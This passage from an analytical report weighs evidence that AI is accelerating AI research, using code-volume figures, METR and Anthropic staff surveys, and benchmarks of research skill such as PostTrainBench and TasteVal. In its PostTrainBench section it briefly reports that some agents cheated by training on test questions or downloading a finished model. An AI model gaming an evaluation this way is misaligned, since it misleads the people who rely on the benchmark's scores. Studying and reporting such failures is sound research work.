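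Google's best-known figure dates from October 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google sells AI coding tools too. Most AI-written code at the time came from autocomplete, which completed code the programmer had already planned and started writing, so Google's quarter and Anthropic's 90% describe quite different ways of working.

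### Why a high share can mean a small gain

A company could report that AI writes 90% of its code in two different situations. The total amount of code may be unchanged, with engineers writing a tenth of what they used to, which saves a great deal of labour. Or engineers may write as much as before while agents add nine lines for each of theirs. That saves no labour and produces ten times as much code, which may or may not be useful. Anthropic's volume figures put it closer to the second case, so the volume deserves more attention than the share.

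Agents also take over the easy code first. Suppose that routine code makes up 90% of a team's lines but only half of its coding time, and that coding is half of the job. If agents write all the routine code instantly, their share of the code reaches 90%, but the whole job goes 1.33 times as fast. In OpenAI's results, its agents still fail most of the hard inference tasks, which suggests that this concern is real.

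AI also writes code that nobody would have written before. In a 2025 passage quoted by a commenter on Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily generate "lots of very low value code". Kwa gives examples of such code from METR, including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

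Some of the extra work is clearly valuable but hard to convert into time saved. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes at Anthropic that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But as with the Bun rewrite, nobody had planned to spend that time on it.

### Kwa's inference from code to research

Kwa nevertheless thinks the eightfold figure contains real information about research. He tries to estimate researcher uplift, by which he means how many times faster all of a researcher's activities would have to go to give the same benefit as AI. He starts from the Cobb-Douglas function, with code and everything else a researcher does as the two inputs:

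Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If AI gives no help with the other work and N stays the same, multiplying code by M multiplies research by M^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, so eight times as much code yields 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as much research.

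This is more than the doubling that Amdahl's law would allow if coding is half the job. But that limit assumes researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions, in which case they could use at most twice as much code. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much. If they spent their time sensibly, they must have substituted extra code for other work, for example by testing an idea instead of arguing about it.

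Kwa then replaces Cobb-Douglas with the CES function and varies σ, which here measures how well code can substitute for a researcher's other work. The result hardly moves:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

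When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time into that other work, so an eightfold rise in code requires an enormous speedup per hour of coding. A modest speedup is enough when code is a good substitute, because researchers then spend nearly all their time coding. These differences in speedup and coding time almost cancel. Kwa considers the top row implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding.

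The cancellation is partly luck, because it works best when code has multiplied by about 7.4 (the square of *e*), which is close to 8. Kwa wrote before the filing appeared. Putting the filing's figure of 45 into the same formulas gives an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5, 6.7 if it is 1, and 12 if it is 2. This range is too wide to be of much use, and its middle value is hard to reconcile with other evidence about Anthropic's pace, so the newest lines are probably worth much less on average than those of 2024.

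Even the eightfold figure overstates the uplift if AI mostly speeds up unimportant code. Kwa models this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and applying only the cube root of the speedup to the high-stakes work. If low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

### Objections to the inference

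Kwa stresses that colleagues at METR disagree with him. The weakest point is the assumption that a line of code does as much as it did before, since AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who did jobs both with and without AI wrote about 1.83 times as many lines with it (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Correcting for this by dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code, and the split model then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa replies that output per person more than tripled after the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, and he doesn't think newer models are much wordier than the ones before them.

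His colleague Nate Rush combines two modest discounts. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.7, and the square root of that is 1.6. Rush also argues more broadly that no single metric can settle what is happening this early, and that Kwa changed his mind too much because of one.

Commenters on the post also suspected that AI code is wordier than human code, with guesses ranging from 25% more lines to at least twice as many. One suggested having an AI delete every line it can from large samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do, then comparing how much of each is left, which Anthropic could do in an afternoon.

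Kwa reasons that people wouldn't write so much code unless it were useful, so code must substitute fairly well for other work. Another commenter reversed the argument, saying that code surely doesn't substitute that well, so people must be writing too much of it. Programmers may enjoy writing it, and a company that publishes code counts gives them a reason to look busy, even if it doesn't reward them for lines of code. Kwa accepts that enjoyment could distort how people spend their time. Programmers might not notice the distortion, since the developers in METR's first trial felt faster while AI slowed them down.

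The same commenter thought that most of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code. Writing that code makes sense for a business, but it adds little to research. This is perhaps the most damaging objection, because the eightfold figure covers the whole company and Anthropic hasn't published a separate figure for research.

Kwa also considers whether the mix of contributors has changed. Anthropic has since supplied better evidence on this question. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so a change in the mix is unlikely to explain the whole rise. This finding doesn't establish how valuable the output was.

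The estimate may also be too low, because Kwa assumes that AI doesn't speed up the half of the job that isn't coding. If AI makes that half even 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. The objections and this correction together leave a range of roughly 1.6 to 3, which is consistent with a real and large gain but doesn't establish that researchers have become twice as productive.

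How much a given researcher uplift speeds up AI progress is also uncertain, because progress depends on chips as well as people. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress rises with the 0.55 power of labour speed. By that formula, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. But in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt puts the uplift needed for a doubling at around 5, and thinks the AI Futures Project's model implies around 8. Anthropic has said a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, which Greenblatt interprets as about 40 and considers far too high. If a similar power law holds for each of these three estimates, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.6, 1.4 or 1.2 times as fast, respectively. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote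 that Claude produced a "large majority" of its merged code, and that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

### The share of R&D work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a measure that goes beyond code. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February.

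IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic calculated the 26% figure. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 entries, 378 of them at the most detailed level. One Claude model researched how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, which appears to be what Anthropic means by leading, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but over 90% of it was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

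This is a better measure than a count of lines because it covers all of model development, including work that produces no code, and because trivial scripts can't inflate it. It is harder to tell whether the ratings are accurate. Two Claude models may share the same mistaken view of what Claude did unaided. Written records also probably overstate the agent's contribution, since they include its every action but may omit a researcher's decision to pursue the idea if it was made in conversation. Anthropic could check the ratings by having the staff who did the work rate a random sample of it themselves.

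The rise is also an uncertain guide to how fast the agents improved. A task counts only once the agent moves from collaborating to leading, so if many tasks were just short of that point in February, a moderate improvement in the agents could have moved a quarter of them past it. The list of tasks also comes from July. If Anthropic used the same list for February, the February rating included work that agents had since made common and left out work that people had stopped doing. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog considers any "fraction of work done by AIs" close to useless because having AI changes what work a company does. That is too strong a criticism of a measure of automation, but it is a fair objection to using the 26% to measure speed.

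On its own, the 26% implies a fairly small speedup. If the work Claude leads used to take 26% of staff time and now takes none, the remaining work takes 74% of the original time, so the company works 1.35 times as fast. Any further gain has to come from the much larger share of work that people and Claude do together.

Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor metrics like this one. An outside check would be useful because the company has reasons to favor a high number, which could help it sell AI and support Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI development.

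Favaro and Clark argue that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, letting it do everything except choose the direction would still bring compounding acceleration, because each person could steer far more work. But steering takes attention, and they report that human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic and that staff have many more ideas than they can pursue. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many now spend time building tools to keep track of the agents instead.

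## Surveys of how much AI speeds up researchers

Estimating uplift from counts of code and agent hours requires assumptions about what the output is worth. Surveyors skip that step by asking the people who do the work how much AI speeds them up. Surveys are cheap, and a company can run one about a model that outsiders haven't seen. But respondents have to compare their month with an imaginary one in which they had no AI.

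### Speed and value in METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. Respondents included 129 academics and doctoral students, who were the largest group, as well as 87 software engineers, 71 other researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR distinguished speed from value, which people often conflate. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. Value is how much more a person's work is worth, to them or their team, because they have AI. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data much faster than she once could, but this adds little value if her project hardly needs one.

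METR asked one question about speed and three about value. To measure value, it asked people how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

The median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and the median for speed was 3 times. METR had expected speed to be higher than value, but was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

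One of the value questions also covered other years. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. So respondents thought their gain had grown by about half in a year and expected it to grow by only a quarter in the next. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that programmers in METR's first trial believed they were getting at that time, when AI was slowing them down. Those programmers were unusually expert in their own projects, so the 349 survey respondents did not necessarily make the same error, but the similarity is some reason to doubt their estimates.

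The answers also fit together less well than they should. Someone who would have needed two months without AI should say they would have produced half the value in one month, yet the two questions gave noticeably different results. METR also expected the number of copies to exceed the number of months, because people who split a job lose time coordinating, but it found no clear sign of this. METR still considers the responses broadly consistent, since the value measures correlate moderately and only 10 of the original 359 respondents gave answers contradictory enough to remove. People may have a general sense of how much AI helps them and give roughly that number whichever question they face.

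Reported gains were higher among people who used AI more, had more experience with it, used Claude Code or Codex, or worked at startups. This could mean that people gain more from the tools with practice, or that people who believe in the tools use them more. METR's own employees reported the lowest gains. METR leans weakly towards the view that they were right to correct for the trial's result, but they may have overcorrected, their work may differ from other respondents' work, or they may have less freedom to move towards tasks that suit AI.

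Seven people claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions, and METR looked at each case. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. A third person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought "more output" described this better than "more value".

The sample is another reason for caution. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own networks, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People with strong views about AI were probably more likely to finish a long questionnaire. As a check on the answers, METR also asked how much pay people would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of that month's salary. That seems low for something that doubles the value of one's work, but the employer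 receives most of that value, and METR treats the result as weak evidence.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic's surveys cover the people whose productivity gains from AI matter most to the intelligence-explosion argument. In 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result. Anthropic published later results in its system cards, the safety documents it releases with its models. The table shows percentage gains as multiples, so a 100% improvement appears as 2.

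| Model | People surveyed | Median uplift | Mean uplift | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18, mostly heavy users of Claude Code | 2 | 3.2 | half said 2 or more |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16, from a wider range of roles | 2 | 2.5 | 1.3 to 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (March 2026) | 130, from research teams | about 4 | about 4 (geometric) | wide |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited survey participants mainly from its 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and took notes before giving an estimate, which is more care than most surveys involve. A majority said they would rather lose the new model than Claude Code. Much of the reported gain therefore came from the software around the model, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of Opus 4.5 alone.

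The Opus 4.6 survey deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles. The mean fell by about a fifth, although the model was better, and Anthropic notes that its earlier surveys had focused on "superusers". A single answer can also shift the mean of such a small group considerably, and one person's eightfold estimate makes up a fifth of the total for all 16 people.

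The Mythos figure comes from a poll on Anthropic's Slack. In the model's system card, Anthropic measured the uplift against "zero AI assistance" and described the answers as widely spread, but didn't give the question's wording. In its June essay, the company added that the question was about output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. It called the overall claim plausible but expected the true uplift in March to have been somewhat lower.

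A few months earlier, Anthropic had set a test for Opus 4.5. It would rule out the model's ability to automate an entry-level researcher only if participants reported a median boost below threefold and fewer than half of them thought the model could do the job. A fourfold median would have failed that test. Anthropic warned at the time that these thresholds would probably change, and the Opus 4.6 survey had none fixed in advance.

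By spring, reported uplift clearly no longer indicated whether a model could replace a colleague. In a separate survey on Mythos Preview, one of 18 participants thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tooling. Its reported weaknesses included handling ambiguous week-long tasks, checking its own work, and research taste. A researcher who supplies those skills herself may still get far more done with its help.

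Anthropic also followed up early staff claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that people had underrated. Still, skilled researchers describing recent events had initially overestimated what the model did.

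### What a true fourfold gain would imply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked out what the fourfold figure would mean if taken literally. On the strictest reading, Anthropic would be just as well off without its AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour without tiring. That speedup would apply to everything they do, including meetings and thinking.

By Greenblatt's formula, with its exponent of 0.55 for labour speed, fourfold labour makes algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast if compute is unchanged. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which gives an overall pace of

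2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75.

He considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the pace between 1.3 and 2.1. If he had believed the central figure, his median estimate of the wait for an Automated Coder would have fallen from four years to about 1.3 years.

He thought a true fourfold gain very unlikely. He guessed, with low confidence, that the gain was 1.55 times for all research labour and 1.75 times for research engineering, and he believed that well-informed Anthropic employees' estimates were closer to 1.5 than to 4. By the same formula, a gain of 1.55 times in research labour gives a pace of progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's index of model ability had risen faster in the run-up to Mythos Preview, but this didn't settle the matter, because the company attributed the faster rise to human research done with little help from the weaker models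 of the time.

Greenblatt suspected that the poll mostly captured "vibes", a general impression of usefulness that would have produced about the same answers under any definition. METR's mismatched value questions are consistent with this. He also pointed to a less demanding definition, in which last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. This implies far less acceleration, because people might have done much of that work only because AI made it easy. Anthropic later described the question as restricted to projects people would have done anyway, which partly addresses his concern. But researchers can also add low-effort extras to a planned project, as with METR's dashboard.

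The argument lost some of its force in the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to run at 1.15 to 1.3 times its normal pace. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about 2. His formula implies an uplift of more than five if research labour alone caused the faster pace. A fourfold gain can therefore no longer be dismissed just because its consequences would be dramatic. But the estimate doesn't vindicate the March poll, which came half a year earlier, and the faster pace may have other causes.

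### METR's criticism of the February risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also used the 16-person survey on Opus 4.6 as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but found the survey inadequate to show this.

The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tooling. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so respondents who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same option as those who put it at 45%. METR classed this as a significant issue, along with its doubt that people can give calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work. It classed the small sample as a minor issue.

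METR also thought the framing might steer people towards low answers. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the safety level at which Anthropic would need stronger safeguards. Staff read in the opening that the results would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. The main question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five people nevertheless answered that replacement was already possible or likely within three months. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one. METR had no reason to think that anyone had been strongly pressured, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. Checking was reasonable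 because several of the five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, but Anthropic should not have checked only the alarming answers, since this left any errors among the other 11 uncorrected.

These flaws could make a model look less capable than it is, whereas most problems with uplift questions make AI look more helpful than it is. The survey put both kinds of question to the same 16 people, so discounting all the answers wouldn't correct it. METR recommended using a larger sample and neutral wording, and either adding a "very unlikely" option below 1% or letting respondents give any percentage.

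METR also objected to the logic of the risk report. If AI did everything in research except choose the direction, it would not have replaced the researchers, but progress could still speed up enormously. A survey about replacement would miss this. In that situation, the second and third steps of the premise would hold before full automation.

### Why reported gains tend to be too high

METR's 2025 trial showed that people are poor judges of their own speed with AI, and comparing it with their speed without AI is probably getting harder. A programmer who last worked without an agent a year ago has to guess how long a job would take by hand, and she has no basis for that guess if she would never have attempted the job by hand.

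Such jobs cause trouble even when the guess is accurate. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a working week building a website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long without it. AI makes no difference to the other 90% of the week. Measured by time, the week's work went

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

times as fast. Measured by value, the gain may be close to nothing, since the academic would otherwise have skipped the website and done something else. In this example nobody has misremembered or exaggerated anything. METR suspects that staff in Anthropic's earlier surveys answered in this way.

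Even if researchers correctly estimate how much AI helps them, their estimates don't measure the speedup in overall AI progress that the explosion argument relies on, because progress also depends on chips. Researchers who prepare four times as many good experiments can accurately report a fourfold gain even if their company can't run any more experiments than before. Similarly, Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast with Mythos Preview because promising ideas still have to be tested at scale.

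METR therefore recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who are closer to decisions about the whole company, though their answers would also be estimates. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that for its investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026, METR read employee surveys alongside internal performance data and figures on training compute and staffing.

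### What a rising series can show

Surveys can still measure how uplift changes over time if people always overstate it by the same factor, because that factor cancels when one survey's result is divided by another's. If reported uplift rises from 2 to 4, for example, real uplift has also doubled, perhaps from 1.2 to 2.4.

The cancellation works only if the same sort of people answer the same question each time, and Anthropic's series doesn't meet that condition. Changing the sample was apparently enough to lower the mean between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The median doubled with Mythos Preview, but the sample had changed again and was eight times as large, so the result doesn't establish that research uplift doubled in a few weeks.

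METR's series uses the same people and wording throughout. Its rise from 1.3 to 2 could be entirely error only if people's overstatement had grown by half within a year. That is possible, because agents keep making more optional work quick to do. The respondents also gave all three figures in one sitting, so anyone who believed that AI was improving would have given rising figures even if their own work had not changed. METR would like to repeat the survey with the same participants, so that it could compare answers given at the time instead of relying on memory.

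Other evidence supports the upward trend in the surveys. The developers who returned for METR's second trial appeared to save time with AI, after losing time with it in the first, and Anthropic's code output rose steeply over the same period. Together with the surveys, this makes it very likely that AI's contribution to research labour grew between early 2025 and mid-2026. The surveys can't show how large that contribution had become, or how much it sped up the company's progress.

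These surveys would be more informative if the answers stopped rising. Enthusiasm, forgotten baselines and extra tasks that take little effort all inflate the answers, so a flat result would have occurred despite them. METR's respondents forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. If the same people then answered 2, after another year of stronger models, overconfidence would be an unlikely explanation.

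## Tests of AI research skill and research taste

Surveys depend on people's guesses about how they would work without AI. Testers can instead give an agent a research problem and compare its result with an expert's. The ability of most interest is research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them, because it determines how much a company learns from a fixed supply of chips.

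In the CES function, better taste works like extra experiment compute. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, doubling taste raises the maximum pace of research from 5.7 to 11.3 times the starting pace. If an agent needs twice as many experiments as the people it replaces, a company that lets it choose them wastes half its experiment compute, however fast the agent writes code. So a lack of taste could stop automation, or better taste could be the main way around a shortage of compute.

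Improving a score that someone else has defined takes less judgment than choosing experiments, which takes less than deciding what to work on. The evidence for AI's ability is strongest for improving a score and weakest for deciding what to work on.

### Improving a fixed score

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, was an early comparison of agents and experts on AI R&D. It has seven research-engineering problems with automatically scored solutions. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. But the experts made better use of extra time, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a similar pattern across later benchmarks, with agents matching experts on short, well-defined tasks and falling behind on long ones.

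METR (2026) measured this pattern with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human's improvement catches up with an agent's. The budget includes wages, AI use and chips. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 in labour, for each 1% improvement. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. When METR reran the final programs by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, their gains proved to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but at a $3,000 horizon, people catch up with the agent when both have gained little more than 1%, because each 1% costs people about $2,500.

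When an agent beats a person on a small budget, a company can't double the gain just by running it again. METR's explanation is that agents find only some kinds of improvement, so a larger budget adds little once they have found those. *FML-bench* (2026), a set of 18 machine-learning research tasks, offers some support for this. An agent called Autoresearch did very well on tasks where small changes to the code often helped, but stalled on tasks where most changes didn't.

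Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, is closer to the work of an AI company. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave agents ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, to post-train small models. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions released by the models' developers. The conference version of the paper reported a higher best score of 27.9%. It also reported that some agents had cheated, for example by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of making one.

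*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that by November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.5% on one of the base models, compared with 44.8% for that model's official version. It beat the official version at calling software tools, where a computer can check the answer, by 93.5% to 84%. But it scored only 13.6% to the official version's 49.2% on ArenaHard, which tests replies to difficult user requests. The official versions are a demanding standard because teams of specialists made them with far more than ten hours of one chip's time.

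Agents look much stronger on code that nobody has optimised. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is. That probably explains much of the contrast with NanoGPT, which people had already been speeding up for over a year. Both results are good evidence that agents can improve a clearly defined score, but the NanoGPT result is a better guide to how much they can add to code that experts have already optimised.

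### AI that makes AI cheaper to build

The best-known practical example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Gemini models propose changes to a program, a computer tests each version, and the system builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The company also reported that AlphaEvolve made a key calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

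Gemini was therefore speeding up its own training, but only slightly. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, ordinary progress produces a 1% gain in about three days. The savings were valuable mainly because Google spends so much on computing. METR adds that developers tend to publicise their successes, and that it is hard to tell how much human effort such a discovery would have taken without AI.

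OpenAI made a larger claim in July 2026, when it said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI didn't mention this contribution in its 81-page system card. Without knowing what the researchers did themselves, outsiders can't tell whether the model made important decisions or carried out a plan it was given.

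### TasteVal

Until October 2026, forecasters had to rely on expert opinion to judge how well AI chooses experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this by separating the choice of experiments from the coding. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next. An attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Human experts used the same agent, so models gained no advantage from programming faster.

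The eight tasks cover areas such as choosing training data, training language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks themselves and keep them secret so that models can't learn the answers, but they published one example that isn't in the test. In it, the researcher has about five billion tokens, or word fragments, of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and must choose 500 million to train a small model on. The model's score is an average in which each language counts equally. There are 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the scarce text and how strictly to filter the rest.

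The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field before starting. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

A model's compute multiplier is the chip time the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed. That score is the worse of their two final scores. If the expert finished with that score after 40 hours and the model reached it after 20, the multiplier is 2. For the newest models, Jaffe and Sherburn measure progress against Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units, because the expert baseline can't be used to measure how far a model goes beyond it.

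| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05–0.24 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

A multiplier of 2.3 is equivalent to doing in about 17 hours what took the best expert 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5 months). The intervals for individual models are wide because there are only eight tasks and results differ enormously between them. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend, and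 dropping the two newest models still gives a doubling time of about three months.

Final scores have risen much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no clear acceleration. The two trends are compatible if extra chip time adds little towards the end of an attempt. If each doubling of chip time raises the score by 11 or 12%, a researcher who uses chips 2.3 times as efficiently would finish about 14% higher, which is Opus 5.5's lead. At high scores, a small improvement in the score can therefore produce a large rise in the multiplier. The multiplier is still the more relevant number for a company short of chips, but it doesn't mean the model's discoveries are 2.3 times as good.

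Opus 5.0 also did better when it thought for longer. Its multiplier rose from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 1.29 at the highest, so more AI labour more than halved the experiment compute it needed. This is direct evidence, on a very small scale, that labour can replace some experiments. But the returns seem to diminish. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the model think still more while its experiments ran, the estimated gain was a further 38% for 53% more total cost, and the interval included no gain.

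### How closely the tasks resemble frontier work

In TasteVal, a model can check its progress against a reliable score, usually in under ten minutes, but researchers at AI companies often have to devise their own measure. To test whether this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to about 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts never tried the tasks with the scoring hidden, so their performance might have fallen just as much. If hiding the score does halve the multiplier and the three-month doubling continues, models would make up the loss in about three months.

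The tasks also didn't require much originality. A Claude model examined 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts, and found no component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either. Of these, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a known component. With 40 hours on one chip, combining known methods well may be the best strategy, so the test can't measure how people and models compare when a problem needs a new idea.

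Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Mistaking chance variation for an improvement does little harm on one chip, but at an AI company it could lead to a large, expensive training run based on a fluke.

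TasteVal differs from frontier research most in scale. It does not test whether a model can tell which small-scale results will hold up in a training run thousands of times larger. Sceptics and advocates of a software explosion disagree mainly on this point. TasteVal also measures one researcher running one experiment at a time, whereas frontier projects last months and involve many people running experiments in parallel.

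Some conditions may have held the models back. Jaffe and Sherburn did little to optimise the software around them, and spent only about a thirtieth as much per attempt on the models as on the experts. AI companies also may not yet have trained their models specifically to choose experiments. This suggests that models could score higher than they did here, though it doesn't make up for the lack of a test at scale.

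### Other tests of judgment

Tests of single decisions give less impressive results. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six frontier models propose small follow-up experiments to seven recent papers on language processing and rank them in advance. A separate agent then tried to run every experiment. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those were also judged non-obvious and beyond the original paper. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than taking the experiment each model had written down first. Models may tend to write their best idea first, in which case the ranking would add little even if their judgment is good.

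Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used language models to predict which of an agent's candidate solutions were worth running. This modestly raised the agent's average score on a research benchmark, from 0.684 to 0.711. The score rose to 0.729 when the predictor could also run small pilot experiments, so much of the benefit in that case came from the extra experiments.

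Comparing models with expert opinion is harder, because experts disagree. For the TASTE benchmark, Anthropic had experienced AI safety researchers rate research proposals, then selected 92 pairs with a clear preference. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers' initial ratings agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time. TasteVal avoids this problem by judging choices by experimental results.

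Anthropic also tested models on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Each model was shown the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was given the session's outcome, compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time. If all decisions resembled one set or the other, wrong turns would have to make up more than two thirds of them for Mythos Preview to win more often than it lost. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence that the models improved than that they match researchers.

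### Agents that run whole projects

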